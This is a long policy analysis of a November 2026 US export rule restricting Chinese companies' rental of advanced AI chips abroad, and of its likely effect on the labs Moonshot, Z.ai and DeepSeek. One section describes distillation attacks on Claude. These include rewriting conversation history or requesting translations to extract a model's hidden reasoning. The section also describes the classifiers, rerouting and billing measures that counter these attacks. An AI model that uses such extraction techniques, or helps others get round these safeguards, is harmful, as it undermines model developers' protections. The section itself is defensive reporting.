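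No country licence is needed if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. But the exporter, reexporter or transferor must still report to BIS, every month according to Stan. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a country licence, while a Japanese or German competitor there cannot.

The exemption removes only the country licence, so if the American company rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Beijing lab, it is still subject to section 744.24. The recommender exemption covers only the data-centre licence, so a Malaysian operator still needs a country licence for chips that will run a shopping site's recommendations. The table shows how the two requirements combine for new shipments of H100s.

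| Location and operator | Chips for Chinese customers | Data-centre licence | Country licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka, Japanese | 500 | No | No |
| Osaka, Japanese | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| Johor, Malaysian | None | No | Yes |
| Johor, Malaysian | 500 | No | Yes |
| Johor, American | 500 | No | No, with reports |
| Johor, American | 1,000 | Yes | No, with reports |

It is less clear how the rule applies to chips that were already in Johor. Morrison Foerster writes that the country licence applies to transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A sale from one Malaysian company to another is clearly a transfer. If a new rental customer also counted as a change of end user or end use, a Malaysian operator would need a licence to rent out even eight installed H100s. BIS probably did not intend this, because the 12,000,000 threshold would then have very little effect in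 the countries BIS is most concerned about.

### How BIS will decide on applications

BIS will review applications for the data-centre licence case by case, without a presumption of approval or denial. It adopted the same policy in January 2026 for sales of the H200 to China. BIS could therefore approve one customer or use while refusing another, so the rule is not a formal ban on large rentals.

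But BIS also writes that the restrictions will "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to use large amounts of advanced computing power remotely. An application to train a leading lab's next model would conflict directly with that aim. The Chinese carmaker with its crash simulations has a better chance of approval. Of the three labs, Z.ai probably has the worst prospects, because it is on the Entity List.

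Even a failed application would give BIS new information about a rental. BIS does not give a review policy for the country licence in its summary of the rule. In 2023 it used a presumption of approval for most of the countries it added to its chip controls, but it has not promised the same treatment to these five.

Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have a conditional 30-day grace period, which AIAIAI.FYI reports ends on 21 December 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), advanced logic chips handled by foundries and chip packagers are presumed to be restricted data-centre chips. The November 2026 rule also narrows the ways these companies can overcome that presumption.

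Because this is an interim final rule, BIS put it into force before asking for comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the aggregation method key subjects for companies to raise. A cloud company with many small Chinese customers has the most to gain from learning whether BIS will count them together.

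## Whether the rental routes are now closed

The November rule largely stops suppliers from providing new chips for big Chinese customers without a licence. Rentals that were already running may continue for now, but data centres with such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS may have little direct power over data centres that carry on without one. How well BIS can enforce the rule is also uncertain, because officials in Washington cannot see who is using a server in Johor.

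John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step" in a 2026 press release. That description is more accurate than the release's headline, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, which implies that the rental routes are now closed.

### New chips

The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. It is equivalent to about one megawatt of H100s, including their servers and networking, or about half a megawatt of B300s. The Speedmatrix lease that DayOne is ending was for 18 megawatts. She is therefore right about sites built mainly for Chinese customers, but a large site with one small Chinese tenant can stay below the threshold.

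Above that level, whether the rental routes are closed depends on BIS, which has promised only to consider applications case by case. The regulations give the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. BIS took about 40 days on average in the 2023 fiscal year, but in August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck because of turmoil at the agency.

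An operator that orders chips when its supplier applies for a licence may lose no time waiting for BIS to approve it. New B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited in Stan (2026), *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. If BIS refuses the licence, the operator has to find another customer or cancel the order.

Some customers will not wait to find out whether the rental routes are closed. Moonshot cancelled a contract in Indonesia, one of the five countries that need a country licence. The contract was for new chips and probably for several times the threshold. The routes are nearly closed to a leading Chinese lab that wants a new training cluster abroad, although BIS could still make exceptions.

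### Rentals that were already running

Any data centre that was providing Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Otherwise, the data centre will "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

This deadline applies to data centres in every foreign country, so an operator in Osaka with a large Chinese tenant has the same 90 days as one in Johor. Stan's article, which follows the Financial Times, says the deadline is for data centres in the five named countries, but that confuses it with the separate country licence.

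The operator must have the licence by 17 February, so an application alone is not enough. The government may take 90 days to decide, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer until the deadline. BIS's summary of the rule doesn't mention an extension for operators whose applications are still pending.

The rule treats a large new rental to a Chinese customer as a transfer because the use of the chips changes. It is odd, then, that BIS asks for a licence even when the same tenant has been using the same servers since 2025, since neither the user nor the use has changed.

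The threat is probably worded this way because BIS has clear authority over the next shipment of chips to an operator, but much weaker authority over a service the operator already provides. On this reading, an operator that continues without a licence after 17 February risks losing its future supply of chips but does not break the law.

On a stricter reading, the operator "must" have a licence and commits a violation every day it continues without one. BIS may prefer this reading, but it makes the phrase about future restrictions hard to explain, because ordinary violations already carry heavy penalties. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. The milder reading fits the text better, though few operators will want to test it in court.

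Under the milder reading, the provision affects operators very unequally. Suppose a neocloud has rented 5,000 B300s to one Chinese company. At the late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour, it takes in about $315 million a year. If it plans to buy nothing more from American suppliers, it might decide that keeping the contract is worth the risk. A cloud company that buys new chips every year would lose far more than one contract, so it has a strong reason to get a licence or end the contract.

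BIS has not said what the restrictions would be or how long they would last. They could range from requiring a licence for an operator's later purchases to adding the operator to the Entity List, and lenders will probably assume the worse outcome.

The exemption for recommender systems also seems to cover existing rentals. Morrison Foerster point out that it interacts with the provision on existing rentals, and BIS uses the word "However" to introduce the exemption immediately after the 90-day deadline. An operator whose Chinese customers use its chips only to rank products or videos therefore probably has no deadline to meet.

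A week after the rule took effect, at least one of the three labs, Moonshot, apparently still had chips to use abroad. Reuters' sources said it might lose its overseas access, in an article that The Business Times carried on 26 November.

### US power over installed chips

US export law still applies to a chip after its sale, and BIS has the most power over illegally supplied chips. Under a long-standing provision called General Prohibition Ten, nobody may use, store, finance or service an item if they know that its supply violated the regulations. The dispute about past rentals therefore affects clusters still in use. If a supplier needed a licence to deliver a cluster built for a Chinese tenant in 2024 and never got one, an operator who knows this could be violating the rules by running the machines, as could a contractor who knows it and repairs them. BIS's reprieve of May 2026 protects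 bona fide operators for now, but BIS could withdraw it.

If the operator bought its chips lawfully, American influence over them is mostly commercial, because the operator will want replacement parts, technical support and eventually newer chips. A cluster cut off from replacement parts would not stop quickly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded roughly 200 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory in 54 days. Even if each had ruined a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 8 per cent of its chips in a year at that rate.

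Losing access to newer chips would hurt more, because customers training leading models want the fastest hardware. An operator that could buy no more chips after February 2027 would still have a working data centre for years, but it would have to keep lowering its prices.

The US government also cannot switch the chips off remotely. Nvidia said in 2025 that its GPUs contain no remote "kill switch". The location software that Nvidia now plans to require from overseas buyers could reveal that a server had moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but it would not detect a Chinese lab renting a server that stays in Johor.

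### What BIS can find out

An inspector can detect smuggling by checking a data centre against a list of serial numbers and finding that a rack is missing. A site that breaks the new rule may still have all its servers in the right place, so the evidence of a breach is in the contracts, invoices and login records, which the operator holds.

BIS can demand such records from American companies. Abroad, it depends much more on local authorities and the operator's willingness to cooperate, although it can punish a refusal by restricting the operator's supplies. BIS agents worked with Singaporean law enforcement when they visited Megaspeed in June 2025.

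To penalise a supplier for breaking the data-centre rule, BIS must also show that the supplier had the required knowledge when it supplied the chips. BIS can show this most easily for the operator, which knows who pays it, and less easily for a server maker several contracts away. BIS has tried to reduce this difference by making exporters and data centres investigate their customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a requirement for overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

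These checks make it harder for a supplier to claim ignorance, but ownership can be difficult to establish. The headquarters of a well-known company like Moonshot or Alibaba is usually easy to identify, but it may be hard to tell who ultimately controls a recently founded subsidiary. Company registers differ in how much they disclose, and an operator cannot compel a customer's shareholders to answer questions. It can refuse a customer whose answers are poor, but it then loses revenue to any competitor that is less careful.

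In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a separate ownership rule, which extended the restrictions on Entity List companies to subsidiaries in which they own at least half, but it suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends then, unlisted subsidiaries of companies like Z.ai will face their parents' restrictions more than five weeks before the February deadline. The new remote-access rule already covers subsidiaries with a Chinese ultimate parent, but only for large amounts of computing power. The ownership rule would cover far more products, with no such threshold.

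BIS has few people to inspect data centres abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered all of South-east Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone now has 55 operating data centres. Even if BIS has since sent more officers, it cannot routinely inspect every site.

The monthly reports that suppliers must file for shipments under the US-headquarters exemption will help BIS track chips in the five countries. Like licence applications, these reports are useful only if companies are honest. BIS may learn most about dishonest companies from competitors, former employees or journalists.

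### The gaps that lawyers and analysts see

Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS's old position on the rental service itself still partly applies, because the rule controls chips. To address this, BIS treats certain new rentals as transfers of the chips, but that approach works less well for old contracts.

If a data centre takes on large Chinese customers only after its chips arrive, its owner or operator must get a licence, rather than the original supplier. BIS has less direct power over a Malaysian operator than over an American or Taiwanese supplier with a large business to protect.

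BIS's summary does not explain why the rule leaves out data centres in the United States that rent to Chinese companies. One possible defence is that the government can supervise a data centre in Texas far more easily than one in Thailand. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs. That proposal would mainly have given the government information, so it would not by itself have ended such rentals.

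The rule also does not cover rentals below the threshold. BIS responds that it is concerned with rentals that provide enough computing power to train or run advanced models.

A bigger weakness is that enforcement depends on the White House's relations with Beijing. ABC News reports that President Trump acknowledged tension between the Treasury and Commerce departments over Megaspeed. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides. A government that delays one listing for diplomatic reasons could approve a licence or overlook a missed deadline for the same reasons. Giving the Treasury and the National Security Council control over the rule's text doesn't remove that possibility, because both answer to the president.

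### Operators look for new customers

Some operators began looking for other customers within days. Stan's article cites a Bloomberg interview with Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for computing power and tracks more than 200 data-centre companies. According to Jain, neoclouds in the Asia-Pacific region that had been selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies have excess capacity and are trying to sell it to customers in the United States and western Europe.

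Jain did not name any seller or buyer, and he has an interest in the story, since an exchange does well when many operators need new customers. But he has a better view of the market than most people, and his account makes commercial sense. An operator that replaces a Chinese tenant with an American one can keep its chips where they are and no longer has to worry about the February deadline for that tenant.

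It is unclear how much of this excess capacity Chinese customers had been using. Some of it may come from contracts that were due to start later, like Moonshot's in Indonesia. An operator may also be looking for American customers as a precaution while its Chinese tenant is still there. DayOne's decision to end its lease with Speedmatrix is better documented, but it followed the Entity List announcement, so it is weak evidence of how operators treat Chinese customers that are not on the list.

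The price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to Liquid Compute's index. That would save about $4.6 million on 1,000 chips over a year. The price had risen steadily before November and was still 58 per cent higher than the $4.55 of a year earlier. Jain expects it to keep falling.

A loss of Chinese demand could well have caused the fall in prices, but the dates make it hard to be sure. Most of the period came before BIS published the rule on 16 November. Midway through, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were rushing to reserve capacity before the rules tightened, which should have pushed prices up. Newer chips can also make older ones cheaper.

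EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. That is about 50% more than Liquid Compute's figure from four days earlier, presumably because the two measure different kinds of contract. Both show the B300's price falling, but EconoTimes reports that the prices of the B200, H100 and H200 rose in the same week. If Chinese customers were leaving the whole market, all four prices would probably have fallen. Those customers may have been renting mainly B300s, or the price changes may have had little to do with the rule.

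The shortage looks much more severe inside China. According to Stan's article, a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen, or $425,000 for each of its eight chips. The price of one chip would cover more than six and a half years of renting a B300 at the late-November price. Such servers are probably smuggled in, so the price partly compensates the seller for the risk. But the gap between the grey-market and rental prices shows how valuable lawful rental was to Chinese companies, and how much some of them might pay to keep it.

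### Pressure on the host countries

BIS cannot supervise foreign data centres by itself, so it has threatened the governments that can. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and will consider restricting their exports to the United States, requiring more licences for the chips they buy, or lowering their status in the export-control system. It may also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

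BIS's summary does not explain what counts as tolerating evasion. Ignoring smuggling clearly counts, but it is less clear what a government should do about a local company that rents chips to a Chinese customer, since the rental may break no local law. The vagueness may be useful to Washington, because a government that is unsure what counts may be more careful.

The threatened new restrictions on host countries could also hurt American cloud companies, which have data centres there. The Bureau of Industry and Security also commits itself in its press release to promoting American technology around the world. Action against individual companies is therefore more likely than action against a whole country.

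CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the same threat to a booming data-centre industry in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Projects there that depend on demand from Chinese AI companies are now at risk.

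The Malaysian government told all 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the rule, according to the Financial Times report that Stan relays. The 62 not yet operating are the most exposed, because many may still have to buy their chips. A project whose chips go to an American company needs no country licence, so Malaysian developers now have a good reason to prefer American tenants.

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia's investment authority is also advising operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies that BIS put on the Entity List on 23 November. This advice goes further than the Entity List, which restricts the supply of controlled goods but does not generally forbid leasing space to listed companies. The trade ministry promised that Malaysia would not become "a channel to circumvent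 export controls" and that it would act against anyone who had broken the law.

Malaysian law gives the ministry more power over smuggling than over rental. Since July 2025 the country has required permits to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. The requirement applies when a server leaves Malaysia. A Chinese company that uses a server in Johor over a network exports nothing under this rule, so the government must rely mainly on advice and its influence over approvals.

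Similarly, a Singaporean minister told parliament in 2025 that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that companies there should take them into account. Singapore does enforce its own laws on trade documents, and it is investigating Megaspeed for possible false declarations. This helps the United States when a company lies about where servers are going, but much less when an operator truthfully discloses that its customer is Chinese.

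Thailand and Indonesia face the same licence requirement and threat of penalties. Any new project there that would use Nvidia chips without an American recipient or user now needs a licence from BIS. This gives Washington influence over both governments, even if they oppose the rule.

### Beijing and Congress

China criticised BIS's guidance in May 2026, and it has shown that it can retaliate. After BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries in September 2025, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi Jinping met that October, and each side then suspended its measure for a year. The US has since extended its suspension of the subsidiary rule by two months, which shows that it still treats some export controls as negotiable.

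The Chinese government may object less than Chinese AI companies to losing rented Nvidia chips. In 2025 its regulators discouraged domestic companies from buying some of the chips Nvidia was allowed to sell in China, partly to help Chinese chipmakers. Restrictions on renting abroad also push demand towards those chipmakers, although they may not be able to meet it soon.

Congress could make the controls harder for a president to relax. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate rentals in which no chip is transferred. Other bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China and have the Commerce Department track the chips after export, according to ABC News. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers are trying to add several export-control measures to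 the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year.

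## What the rule does to the three labs' next models

The argument that the November rule will slow Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek has four premises: the labs needed rented overseas capacity, the rule takes it away, nothing else can replace it in time, and losing it caused the delays now visible. The first premise is well supported for Moonshot, plausible for Z.ai and weakly supported for DeepSeek, and the rule does stop most large new rentals. The cause of the delays and how soon the labs could find other chips are much less certain.

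### Which models are late

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It had not released the model by 26 November, and two unnamed people told Reuters that the project was behind schedule. KIberblick reports that Z.ai was then aiming for the end of the year, though one of Reuters' sources thought the new US restrictions could delay the launch until 2027.

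Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its next major model, Kimi K4, would not be due until January 2027 at its usual six-month interval. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot reportedly expects the interval to stretch to a year if it loses its overseas access entirely, which would delay K4 until around mid-2027. Moonshot has kept improving K3 and published the weights of an updated version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November.

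Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which had not happened when Reuters reported the forecast. The Indonesian contract that Moonshot cancelled would have started in 2027 at the earliest, so those chips could have contributed little to a January release. They would have mattered more for the model after K4.

DeepSeek's next model, V5, has no reported release date, and there is no good evidence that it has been delayed. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the labs with stalled flagship models, but the only support it gives is an estimate by DeepSeek researchers. In October, they reportedly thought that a lag of three to six months behind the best American models could grow to nine months if American labs stopped distillation completely. That estimate, which comes from The Information's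 *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, concerns distillation rather than chips and predates the rule.

The timing makes it hard to blame the rule for GLM-5.5's delay. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Z.ai had planned to release the model that month. Training and testing a model of that size takes months, so the project was almost certainly late already. The person who warned of a delay into 2027 attributed the existing delay partly to safeguards against distillation. Engineering problems could also have contributed, because GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the model Z.ai released in November.

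Even the forecast for GLM-5.5 needs explaining, because rentals that were already running do not need a licence until 17 February 2027. The rule should not have stopped Z.ai from finishing by December on chips it was already renting. Z.ai's provider may have withdrawn early, or Z.ai may have needed extra chips for the last stages of training. Z.ai may also lack the chips to serve the finished model. At one byte per parameter, a single copy of GLM-5.5 would fill the memory of 38 H100s, and a popular service runs many copies.

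### How American labs resist distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, saves the answers and trains another model to reproduce them. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model is not in itself illegal, but it breaks Anthropic's terms of service.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to Constantin, and nearly 200 million to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International. Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

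Distillers especially want the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes a test of how much this reasoning helps. Anthropic trained copies on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A copy trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of the problems, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent and so failed 44 per cent more problems.

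Anthropic therefore concentrated on protecting its models' reasoning. Accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history of its newer models, a restriction Anthropic calls "preserved thinking". Before that, an attacker could keep rewriting earlier parts of a conversation until the model revealed its reasoning. Anthropic also stopped its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

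A two-stage classifier, software that sorts requests, then looks for attempts to extract the reasoning in other ways. For example, it catches requests to translate the reasoning into another language. It wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand. Users who keep trying get tighter usage limits on their accounts. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for the requests it blocks, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

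Some suspected distillers still get answers, but worse ones. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude Fable passes such requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. According to KIberblick, which cites The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic have increasingly weakened or rerouted answers since September, and Chinese researchers suspect that the answers contain watermarks. Distillers can discard answers they know came from a weaker model, but undetected bad answers would do more harm because distillers would train on them.

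Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and it cannot count extraction that it fails to detect. The labs also still have the answers they collected before September, so a 90 per cent fall in new data may weaken their next models by much less than that.

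Distillers can also turn to other companies' models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic was urging other American companies to adopt similar defences for this reason. According to Reuters' sources, Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models by late November. One source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work, which suggests that the new sources of data had not fully made up for the old.

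Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers. It also warns that its defences may force some legitimate customers to change their software, such as programs that compress long conversations by rewriting earlier parts.

### Why the two causes are hard to separate

American labs strengthened their safeguards against distillation about two months before the rule took effect, so both will affect the models due this winter. Both also affect how far the labs' computing power goes, because distillation reduces the amount they need. Without a stronger model's help, a model may have to generate thousands of attempts to learn to solve hard problems, with training rewarding those that succeed. A good worked solution from another model makes many of those attempts unnecessary. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on a review of more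 than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, described distillation as a way for China to offset the limits on its access to chips.

A lab that loses both distilled data and rented chips therefore needs more computing power and has less of it. Suppose a lab needs 100 units of computing power to build a model without distilled data, or 70 with it, and its chips provide 10 units a month in total, including 7 from those in China.

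| Distilled data | Overseas chips | Units needed | Units a month | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Available | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Lost | Available | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Available | Lost | 70 | 7 | 10 |
| Lost | Lost | 100 | 7 | 14.3 |

Either loss alone delays the model by three months, but both together delay it by more than seven. The 1.3 months beyond the sum of the separate delays occur only with both losses, so there is no correct way to assign them to the rule or to the safeguards. The numbers are invented, but the same problem applies to any lab that used both rented chips and distilled data.

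DeepSeek's researchers expected a complete end to distillation to add three to six months to the Chinese lag. Moonshot expects a complete loss of overseas chips to add at least six months to the interval between its releases. These figures measure different things, and both are insiders' guesses about extreme cases, but they give little reason to think that the rule matters far more than the safeguards against distillation.

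### Chinese chips as a replacement

Huawei makes the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Its Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, roughly four-fifths as many as an H100 and a third as many as a B300. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of these chips in 2026.

If Huawei met that plan, the year's output would equal about 470,000 H100s on paper. Chinese companies reportedly used the equivalent of about a million H100s in foreign clouds in 2026. Replacing all of that would take about two years of 910C production at the planned rate, and Chinese companies already wanted those chips for other work. The labs probably account for a small share of the overseas total, though, so one lab could replace its own loss if it got priority over other buyers.

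Having chips also does not guarantee successful training. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips and met persistent technical problems, even with Huawei engineers helping. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips instead. Zhipu did train an image generator, GLM-Image, on Huawei hardware and released it in January 2026, but the model has only about 16 billion parameters.

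EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports comments from a Bloomberg broadcast by Wei Sun, an analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Sun thinks Chinese chips can do some inference, but that training the most advanced models requires the most advanced processors. She expects the gap with American companies to widen over the next two years as they adopt more powerful Nvidia chips. Huawei is also improving its chips and published plans to release the Ascend 950DT, which it designed partly for training, at the end of 2026. Even if that chip arrived on time, it would be too late for a model due in January.

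Z.ai has already switched on part of its data centre for Chinese chips, which gives it a head start over Moonshot. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin, so it apparently has no large supply from them yet. It would have to order the chips, wait for them and adapt its training software.

DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some of its training and inference. If it is training V5 on them, as the Korean press has reported, losing rented Nvidia chips would do little to delay the model. Problems with the Huawei chips, as in 2025, would be more likely to delay it.

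### Licensed Nvidia chips

Chinese companies can also buy some Nvidia chips under the January 2026 licensing rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security limited its case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include the H200 but not the B200.

The conditions restrict the number of chips as well as the type. Nvidia may ship at most one H200 to China for every two it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. BIS expected the new policy to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, although one application can cover many thousands of chips.

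The policy applies only to chips that go from the United States to users in China or Macau. If Moonshot's subsidiary in Singapore applied for the same H200s, BIS would presume that it should refuse. This reverses the usual pattern in export controls, and a lab therefore cannot use the January rule to replace a cluster it rents abroad with one it owns there.

A Chinese cloud company could import H200s and rent them to labs in China, but the application must list the Chinese companies that would use the chips remotely. BIS could therefore refuse an application that listed Moonshot. The importer must also block access by prohibited parties, such as companies on the Entity List, which seems to rule out Z.ai as either a buyer or a renter.

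Beijing must also approve sales under this policy. In January 2026 Reuters reported that China had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total and had conditionally approved purchases by DeepSeek. A month later Nvidia told investors that it had licences from Washington for only small amounts and had so far earned nothing from them. If all 400,000 chips were delivered, they would equal about 40 per cent of China's reported overseas capacity. Most would go to the large platforms, which could rent some out or free up other chips for the labs.

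### Nvidia chips already in China

A researcher interviewed on the same Bloomberg broadcast estimated that China's domestic AI computing power comes in roughly equal parts from Chinese-made chips, chips imported under licence or before the controls, and chips imported by evading the controls. About two-thirds would therefore still come from imported chips. EconoTimes stresses that the estimate is uncertain, especially for smuggling.

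These chips are already in use, so a lab that needs more of them has to outbid another customer. Smugglers may also be bringing in fewer new chips. The researcher thought that smuggling had peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, although smugglers may have become better at hiding shipments. Prices inside China have risen, which suggests that the chips are harder to get.

A lab can free some of its existing Nvidia chips for training by moving inference to Chinese chips. If it has 10,000 H100s in China and uses half of them to answer users' requests, moving that work to Huawei chips would free 5,000. This is probably the quickest way to replace some of the lost capacity.

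If Moonshot lost half its computing power but quickly replaced half of that loss, the interval between its models would be about eight months, compared with a year if it replaced none. This assumes that the interval depends only on computing power.

Renting elsewhere is less promising. The rule also covers large rentals in Europe, where Moonshot has stepped up its search. Data centres in the United States seem to be exempt, but providers there may be reluctant to rent to Moonshot, which a senior White House official has accused of breaking export controls, or Z.ai, which is on the Entity List.

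The premise that nothing can replace rented capacity in time is therefore reasonable for training a flagship model within the next few months, but overstated for inference. It fits Moonshot best, because Z.ai has more Chinese chips of its own and DeepSeek may already have based its next model on Chinese chips.

### GLM-5.4 and models that need fewer chips

On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it developed from an earlier 750-billion-parameter model. According to The Business Times, the company credits a change of design for GLM-5.4's ability to match models of two to three trillion parameters. If so, Z.ai could deliver much of what it wanted from GLM-5.5 without training a model four times as large.

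The design appears to be a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers more than once. The repetition gives the model more steps in which to work on a problem without adding weights. This saves a lot of memory. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.4 fits on ten H100s, so a rental just below the new rule's threshold could hold 75 copies of it, compared with 19 of a 3-trillion-parameter model. (Both figures ignore the working memory that each conversation needs.)

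But repeating a layer takes about as much calculation as adding another layer of the same size, so a looped model still needs fast chips, even though it is easier to fit on a small cluster. Z.ai would also have little reason to continue with GLM-5.5 if GLM-5.4 could do everything a 3-trillion-parameter model could do. Constantin calls GLM-5.4 a stopgap, which seems right.

Efficient designs have helped Chinese labs before, and they let a lab do more with the chips it has left. Sun thinks DeepSeek is better placed than Z.ai or Moonshot partly because of its work on such designs. But American labs can use the same ideas on many more chips, particularly when Chinese labs publish their methods. Efficient designs may therefore shorten the delay to a Chinese model without reducing the American lead.

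### What Tencent and Alibaba said

Two much larger companies described similar problems in November. According to EconoTimes, Tencent said its next-generation model would be delayed and development would slow. That is a stronger statement than its president's remark to investors about short-term disruption. Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028. It also said it would train its next model on chips made in China.

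These statements are better evidence than the reports about the labs because they come from companies that can face legal consequences for misleading investors. But executives still have some freedom in how they explain bad news, and blaming US policy is more comfortable than blaming their own engineers. Tencent's president spoke on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, so the statement was either a forecast or a response to earlier shortages.

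Tencent is still a useful comparison for separating the effects of chips from those of distillation. The News International reports that in September Anthropic accused Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of distillation, but not Tencent. If Tencent relied less on distillation, its delay is clearer evidence that a chip shortage can slow a model even without the safeguards. But Tencent may have distilled models without being caught, or used models from companies other than Anthropic.

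Chinese chips might fill the gap around 2028, judging by Alibaba's statement. Alibaba designs its own chips and can spend far more than any of the three labs, yet it does not expect its cloud business to recover fully until then. The labs need fewer chips, so they might get enough sooner, but they also have less influence over suppliers. If they had to wait as long as Alibaba, they would lose at least a year, or two generations of models at Moonshot's usual pace.

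### Does the rule serve American aims?

Supporters of the rule want the United States to increase its lead in AI. They can cite Moonshot's forecast, which implies that losing overseas chips would roughly halve the pace of its releases. They can also cite an estimate from the Bloomberg broadcast that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent. Chinese companies could partly make up for that difference by renting abroad, so restricting the rentals should increase the US advantage.

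Critics reply that four years of chip controls left Chinese labs only three to six months behind, by the DeepSeek researchers' estimate, so controls may not produce a much larger lead now. Supporters rightly point out that during those years the labs could rent the restricted chips and distil American models. The labs' success then is weak evidence of how they will perform once they can do neither.

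The critics' strongest evidence is that Alibaba now plans to train its next model on Chinese chips and Moonshot is about to approach Chinese chipmakers. Each such customer gives the chipmakers revenue, and its engineers help fix the software problems that have kept others away. Experts in an AFP report carried by Deccan Chronicle said the restrictions limit access to chips in the short term but increase Beijing's incentive to develop its own.

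Supporters can reply that Beijing already had plenty of incentive. It was discouraging purchases of some Nvidia chips in 2025, and Z.ai built its data centre for Chinese chips before the rule existed. Chinese chipmakers are limited more by shortages of advanced manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory than by a lack of customers, and Washington is reportedly considering further restrictions on sales of both. This reply is strong on the number of chips China can make but weaker on software, where experience with demanding customers such as Moonshot could help Huawei even if its factories produce no more chips.

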